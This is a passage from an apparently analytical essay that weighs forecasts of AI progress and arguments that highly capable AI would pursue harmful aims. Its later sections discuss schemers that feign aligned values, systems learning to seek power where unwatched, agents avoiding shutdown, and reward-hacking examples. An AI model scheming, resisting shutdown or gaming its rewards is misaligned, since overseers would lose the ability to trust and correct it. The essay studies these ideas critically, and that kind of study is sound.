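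Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop falls much further short. He estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that it is five to ten times too weak. In the economists' model, a shortfall of that size would mean AI had multiplied research output by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That is far below what Anthropic's staff believe, but it overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers elsewhere reported in a METR survey in early 2026. Better measurements of research output could show whether Naam or the staff are closer, and the companies have most of the data.

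Measuring the speed of progress would not be enough, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows with a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

In the ratio R = χa/σ, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder research becomes in the meantime. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If an improvement could raise productivity by 30 percent while research gets 20 percent harder, and half the gain survives, R is 0.5 × 30 / 20, or 0.75, and the effect fades. If 80 percent survives, R is 1.2 and the effect grows. A company could therefore raise R above 1 by reviewing AI-written code faster, without a more intelligent model.

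In this model, more money and chips can speed up progress without changing R. A doubled pace like the one METR found at Anthropic could therefore occur with R above or below 1. Soon after R passes 1, the acceleration would be too slight to notice. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Burtsev's analysis shows how much that conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and that the recent speed-up is not enough to establish whether it does.

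The loop can sustain itself even if no single company has an R above 1, because improvements spread between companies. If each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of another at home and 0.4 at the rival, neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev also calculates how long various strengths of feedback would take to produce general AI and then superintelligence. The gap between the two is 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest. These figures show how sensitive the outcome is to feedback, but they aren't forecasts, because he chose the strengths for illustration.

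A self-sustaining loop might also improve AI at only some kinds of work. The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI software, where a computer can check most results within hours. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration, in programming, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could solve one long-standing mathematics problem after another while improving only slowly at work whose results are hard to check. The gains might spread later, for instance if narrow systems discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

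## What a claim about timing adds

With r at 2, the growth model gives ten doublings of AI software in 20 months, but it doesn't give a start date. No other step in the chain so far contains a date either. To predict a year, a forecaster has to add premises about how fast the inputs to AI are growing, how long somebody will keep paying for them, and what might get in the way.

Those premises can move the date by years. Google DeepMind's researchers estimated that effective computing grows elevenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years. If investment stopped rising while computing kept getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving, the same increase would take 4.6 years, even though nothing about the nature or limits of intelligence would have changed.

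### Why anyone needs a date

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe soon after it arrives, and puts the chance of its arrival at 30 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2100. Her estimate of the risk is then 6 percent by 2035 and 18 percent by 2100. Two people who share her views could each quote a different one of these figures without its date and wrongly think they disagreed.

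The date also affects how much people will have done to prepare. Take invented figures again. Early and late arrival are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if AI arrives early and 8 percent if it arrives late, because researchers and governments have had longer to work on the problem. Overall:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.14

If new evidence raises the odds of early arrival to 80 percent, the total rises from 14 to 17.6 percent. If the odds fall to 20 percent, the total falls to 10.4. News about timing can never push it below 8 or above 20, and the whole effect comes from the 12-point gap between the two cases. Someone who expects people to waste the extra years should assume a smaller gap and care less about dates. (The gap could even run the other way, if a later project started with far more chips and moved faster once it succeeded.)

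Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a different reason to worry less about speed. They argue that benefits and harms come when organisations deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to step in, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. This is plausible for an AI doctor, which hospitals would have to accept, but less so for AI that a company uses in its own laboratory to build the next AI, because no outside institution has to approve that use.

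A date also makes the argument testable. A prediction that people will probably build superintelligence by 2030 can turn out to be wrong, whereas nobody can ever disprove that they will build it some day.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed early attempt to estimate when an AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked how much computing it would take to train one, and when somebody could afford that much. No such system existed to measure, so she based her estimates on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years or so (about 10⁹ seconds). At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. She put most weight on figures in between, which she based on how much training a neural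 network of roughly the brain's size might need. Adding forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending gave her a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. That is 17 years of progress if effective computing grows tenfold each year, or 56 years if it doubles each year.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this kind of forecast had failed before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the number of operations a brain performs does not show how many a very different design would need, just as nobody could have worked out how much fuel an airliner burns from a bird's energy use. He declined to name a year himself, but admitted that his behaviour suggested a median estimate well before 2050.

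He was right that the anchors could not determine a date, and 2050 now looks late. But his objection did not provide a way to find a better one. Cotra's biological comparisons fell out of use, but later forecasters still use versions of her method for tracking computing, prices and algorithms.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. People took it seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post forecasting the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most of Kokotajlo's conclusions, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but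 say those about its social effects mostly got the direction wrong.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. The two can differ by years because AI might be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 15 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, she has ruled out years to which she had given a total of 20 percent.

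Some newspapers missed the distinction when the AI Futures Project published a new model around the end of 2025, and reported that the group had put off the end of the world. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the coverage contained substantial errors. The forecasts did move, sometimes earlier and sometimes later.

| Published | Milestone | Expected date |
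|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | Both in 2027, in the story |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would prefer its AIs alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

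In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their AI 2027 scenario with events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid 2029.

The August method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date is November 2027. If the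 doubling time is five months but present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible figure, the date is spring 2030. Nobody has measured the inputs well enough to choose between these dates.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4 percent chance. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028.

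The February date deserves the least trust. A model that gave what happened a probability under 4 percent probably has something wrong with it, and its few remaining runs may have matched events for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it either. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

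### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of this kind draw on a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The model itself may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model try the same tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

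The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months. For any target,

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

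A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.63 doublings from 27.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid 2028) |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid 2030) |

The level of the curve is less certain than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so at the fast rate it would shift every date in the table by only about four months.

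The evidence is weakest for long tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so a claim that AI progress is exponential, or is stalling, may only reflect the scale used.

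Even if the extrapolation holds, an AI with a horizon of a month would still fail at half of month-long tasks. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

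Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside the companies. He compared estimates of AI's horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon he extrapolated from test scores was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data for the same models and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's real horizon was around 12 minutes.

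The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the test horizons from an index of general capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If the factor of 33 is right and stays constant, real work would trail the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate, and what the forecasts predict would still happen, but later. Naam thinks the gap is widening, since OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company can't show whether it will, and this horizon is probably the most useful number for the companies to keep publishing.

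### The objection that growth curves flatten

Nothing grows exponentially for ever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and its curve bends into an S shape, or sigmoid. Sceptics often say that AI will do the same. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, agrees but argues that this is no reason to expect the bend now. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, as energy forecasters have with solar power's growth. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did better than they predicted.

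Alexander would rather people modelled what drives the trend. For someone who can't, he proposes Lindy's Law: expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next b years is

b / (a + b)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, seven years ago, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

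This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks that calling the trend a sigmoid settles the matter. But the result depends on which trend we use. AI has been improving for at least seven years, but the fast pace is much more recent. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. For a trend about three years old, the formula gives a 40 percent chance of an end within two years, and a 21 percent chance of an end before the horizon reaches a month. The table's September 2027 date depends on the faster trend continuing.

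The forum post also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. While reinforcement learning used a small share of the computing budget, companies could increase that share much faster than the total budget grew. They can't do this once the share is large, so the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet, but this is still the kind of argument Alexander asks for, because it gives a mechanism and a date.

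His examples are also all failed predictions. He could have included the people who correctly said that aircraft would stop getting faster. He mentions the airspeed record himself, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for more speed. Limits on what investors will pay may also slow AI progress long before physical limits do. The level at which progress flattens matters as much as the timing, since a plateau above the dangerous level would leave the danger in place.

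### How past forecasts compared with events

The 2022 tournament on existential risk is the best check on forecasters so far, because 169 people answered the same questions in advance. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary questions, and the others were mostly experts in the relevant fields. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and shows that everyone had underestimated progress in AI.

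| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

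The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate all technology, and it would be a mistake to correct every forecast of a new technology by moving it to an earlier date.

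Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. This gives some support to extrapolating trends, although the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The four AI questions are a small sample, and all concern tests with clear answers, where AI has advanced fastest, so they don't show that the same people underestimated how fast AI would advance in offices or laboratories. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risk.

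Specialists have since guessed both too high and too low. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that summer. They did not, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her guess much too conservative and suggested over 100 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is closer to her original guess, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the measurement and the guess are not quite comparable.

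### When a missed date counts against the argument

A missed date refutes the premise that produced it, usually a trend. It barely weakens the claims about possibility, aims and power, and an early arrival wouldn't confirm them. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings at Anthropic moved him strongly towards an early date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

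The bolder a forecast, the more a miss should count against it. Suppose a reader is 50 percent confident in each of two accounts of AI, one giving powerful AI a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and the other 10 percent. If 2030 passes without it, the reader's confidence in the first account should fall to 25 percent. If the accounts had instead given it 20 and 5 percent, confidence in the first should fall only to 46 percent. But if they gave those same odds for each of three successive periods and it never arrived, confidence in the first should fall to 37 percent, even though the forecaster could fairly excuse each miss.

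Moving a predicted date is not a fault in itself. The *AI 2027* forecast moved later and then earlier, each time with evidence that others could at least argue about, while the intermediate steps kept arriving at two thirds or more of the predicted speed. Postponement becomes a bad sign when the goal never gets closer and the intermediate steps don't appear. Drexler's nanofactory came close to that in the two decades before the carbon experiments of 2026. Such a record should lower confidence in the original analysis as well as the date, because it suggests that the analysis left out an obstacle.

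We can test the fast forecasts for AI over the next year. If the best time horizon on comparable tasks is still below 60 hours at the end of 2027, the doubling time will have lengthened to nearly a year, and anyone who relied on a doubling time of 3.6 months should admit that the trend has broken.

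## Whether a very capable AI would have harmful aims

A forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by 2028 contains nothing about what that system would try to do. The usual argument that its aims would be harmful has four steps:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Intelligence does not settle which goals they pursue.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
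4. Most goals give a system a reason to gain power, which would bring it into conflict with people.

In 2012 Nick Bostrom named the second step the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to make paperclips. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Programmers could write a chess program that tries to lose, but that doesn't make such programs common.

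The fourth step is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro argued for the claim in 2008, and Bostrom later listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources among these means.

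The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, defends a strong form of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligent AI will very likely be goal-oriented and will very likely have the wrong goals. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, though a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

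Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, they believe that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. The essay objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That is fair for their claim about superintelligence, which nobody can observe yet, but researchers can check whether training gives present systems aims their developers did not intend.

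### What it means for an AI to have a goal

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A utility maximiser gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. It has a reason to control anything that affects the score, so many goals would make it dangerous. But no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large.

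Real systems vary in how much they look for new ways to reach a goal. An ordinary thermostat is near the bottom of this scale. A thermostat that upgraded the house, paid for research and built a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit would be near the top. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay low on the scale. A robot might reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for new ways to do so.

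The reasons for expecting AI to have goals may therefore support only the weaker kind of goal-directedness. Companies will pay for an AI that gets a job done, but not for one that does it by any means, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Some theorists also argue that a system with inconsistent preferences will have reason to make them more consistent. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but notes that nobody has measured its strength, and that such a system might create a new inconsistency while repairing another.

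Events since 2022 have weakened part of her case. She suggested that most demand might be for systems like that year's GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies now give AI agents whole tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a day or more.

But an agent that spends a day repairing a program need not care about anything that happens after the program works. Grace compares this with a timed game of chess, in which a player who only wants to win that game should not spend the time gathering resources. Seeking power is worthwhile only for goals that extend far enough into the future. Ngo was least confident in his premise about agents with large-scale goals, and the growth of the agent business is much weaker evidence that AIs will have large-scale goals than that they will be agents.

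### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The premise that intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

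Müller and Cannon use Omohundro's imaginary chess computer as an example. It works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no risk of anyone turning it off. Real chess programs have no information about anything beyond the board. To reach these conclusions, the machine would have to reason about its whole situation, including the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also ask whether winning at chess matters.

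In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a very capable AI could question its goal, but would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it would usually keep its goal.

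Häggström allows that a machine would sometimes change its final goal. A machine whose final goal is paperclips would do so if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in its path unless the first changed its goal, and promised a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. But a machine that gave up paperclips because it found something worthier would never have had paperclips as its final goal.

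Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a superintelligence ought to be able to have, such as that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that intelligence helps an agent reject false beliefs as well as reach true ones, so a cleverer machine is less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese. Whether it would conclude that killing all humans is bad depends on whether moral facts exist independently of anyone's goals, a question Häggström does not settle.

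His reply works for a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal, but that design is hypothetical, and he doubts that even people have final goals in this sense. A system with a loose collection of aims, as people have, might well revise them on reflection. It could become kinder, or it could discard a restraint that its developers had instilled. Müller and Cannon therefore give a good reason to doubt that a bad goal must last, but no reason to expect a good one. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

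### How far training misses its target

Training can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, which it did by putting a bucket over its head.

Training can also produce the wrong aim when the reward is right, because a different aim may earn the same score. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

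Punishing bad behaviour may not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that because power often helps a system earn rewards, negative feedback could teach the system to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

Thorstad accepts that training will miss to some degree, but asks how far. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned and harmless. For a catastrophe, the system must care so little about people losing control, or so much about something else, that it would accept this loss as a price. He separates three claims that people often run together:

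- Power would help many agents to reach their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Evidence that something would help an agent achieve its goals is therefore poor evidence that the agent would do harm to get it, which the argument needs to show.

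Thorstad also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make the mistakes in the classic stories. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad described the same task to GPT-4o, now an old model, and asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that AI need not be literal-minded, but weak evidence about its aims, because a system that understood morality and did not care about it could write the same answer.

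Grace makes a different case for tolerance. People's values differ, so a future shaped by an AI with values within the human range should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people. Yudkowsky, however, has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI learned everything people care about except avoiding boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever.

Grace replies that a face without a nose is also badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A system that has learned from many examples tends to make small errors, whereas someone drawing from memory might omit a whole feature. She expects AI that learns human values to make small errors too, unless it only pretends to have learned them.

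But a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a planner may search for the plan with the highest score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is useless but scores higher than every good plan because of a small error in the scoring. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will choose a useless one about 0.1 percent of the time. A system that picks from 100,000 plans will almost always choose a useless one.

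*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an example of this kind, an imaginary hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope add that it would be unlikely to pick a plan to blackmail the management, because such a plan would not resemble the safe ones it had learned from. So Grace's reassurance is weaker for systems that search through many plans than for systems that imitate, but the resulting failure may be that the system is useless rather than that it tries to seize power.

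### Counting possible goals

A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' values while planning to pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, whom Belrose and Pope quote, gave a reason to expect training to produce one, other things being equal. A system that scores well in training because it has suitable aims must have fairly specific aims. A schemer scores well so that it can pursue a different aim later, and that aim could be almost anything, so there are "more" possible schemers.

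*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails for machine learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the other problems wrong, so by counting them we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, such networks learn patterns that carry over to new problems.

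Another team deliberately searched for bad solutions, networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. It found many, some of them close to the network that ordinary training had produced, which got 98.5 percent of the new cases right. Training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, and counting the possible solutions doesn't account for this.

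That is a convincing objection to getting a probability from a count, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. Researchers spent decades choosing methods that work on new data, and they could recognise failures because a network that has only memorised its training data does badly on new data. A competent schemer would pass its tests, so the same trial and error might not remove it.

Carlsmith prefers a weaker version of the argument, which he calls hazy. It holds that many paths seem to lead to a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that an equally hazy argument once persuaded many researchers that large networks would fail. They are right that this intuition has a poor record, but that is more a reason to distrust it than to believe the opposite.

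Belrose and Pope think an AI has no separate "slot" where any goal could go. In their view, its goals are patterns in its behaviour, which training copies from data, so developers can predict them by studying the data. This is most reassuring for a model that imitates human writing. Companies have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which the data consist largely of the model's own attempts and training strengthens the ones that scored well. By Belrose and Pope's reasoning, a model trained this way should also learn any trick that scored well and that its developers didn't notice.

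### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some critics, including Pinker, think people who fear power-hungry AI are projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace the intuitions on both sides with mathematics.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and it always follows the best possible route. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

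POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward from the best route starting at s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

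A small example shows how the main proof works. Suppose a robot will end up in room A, in room B, or switched off, and these outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders. One of the rooms is worth the most in the other four, so the robot avoids being switched off in those. Any three different values give the same result.

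Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the outcomes open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of arranging them among the outcomes favour the first action as the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single outcome, so agents that seek a high long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities.

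They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would take resources from people. Their agents also behave optimally, which real trained systems rarely do. They acknowledge that "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice because designers try to specify good rewards. Turner now thinks that counting arguments provide almost no evidence about what training will produce.

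Thorstad argues against the theorems with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the robot can choose between 20 sheep-counting states and two rooms, the final state it prefers is in Dreamland in 20 of every 22 cases. Perhaps the robot would go there, which would give developers an easy way to make it safe. Or perhaps it would recognise that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

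The second answer is more plausible, but it damages the argument because it makes the count depend on how finely the mathematician divides up the world. A defender could say that a machine's real-world options differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas sheep do not. That may be true, but it is a claim about which goals machines will have, and the theorems were meant to work without any such claim.

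Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals much about the values it actually has. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Helping comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of those four acts, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to end up preferring it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns each possible future a random score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are each as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are.

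Gallow does find three biases in more complicated choices. Sia tends to favour acts with more predictable results (if the scores follow a bell curve), to keep its present desires in many situations, and to choose acts that leave more choices for later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose somebody offers Sia ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Other things being equal, Sia will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it will wait nine times in ten.

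The arithmetic is the same as in the robot example, so Gallow and Turner agree that random goals favour keeping options open. Gallow denies that this amounts to a drive to survive or gather resources. The same bias can favour Russian roulette over a safe choice if the safe choice ends the game and each round Sia survives brings another choice. An act the bias favours can also still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

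He adds that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to pursue it because he values the time more. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

The independent scores are the most questionable part of Gallow's model. An agent that wanted more paperclips would give high scores to all the futures with many paperclips, and could use steel and energy to reach any of them. Independent scores almost never form such a pattern. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that the way he distributed probability over desires was the right part to object to, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead.

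*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains an important truth, but that in many situations it does not help to predict what an agent will do, because no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options.

### Where the probability has to come from

Carlsmith, Turner and Gallow all reason about a range of possible goals. To turn "most possible goals" into a probability, they need a measure, a rule that gives each goal a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

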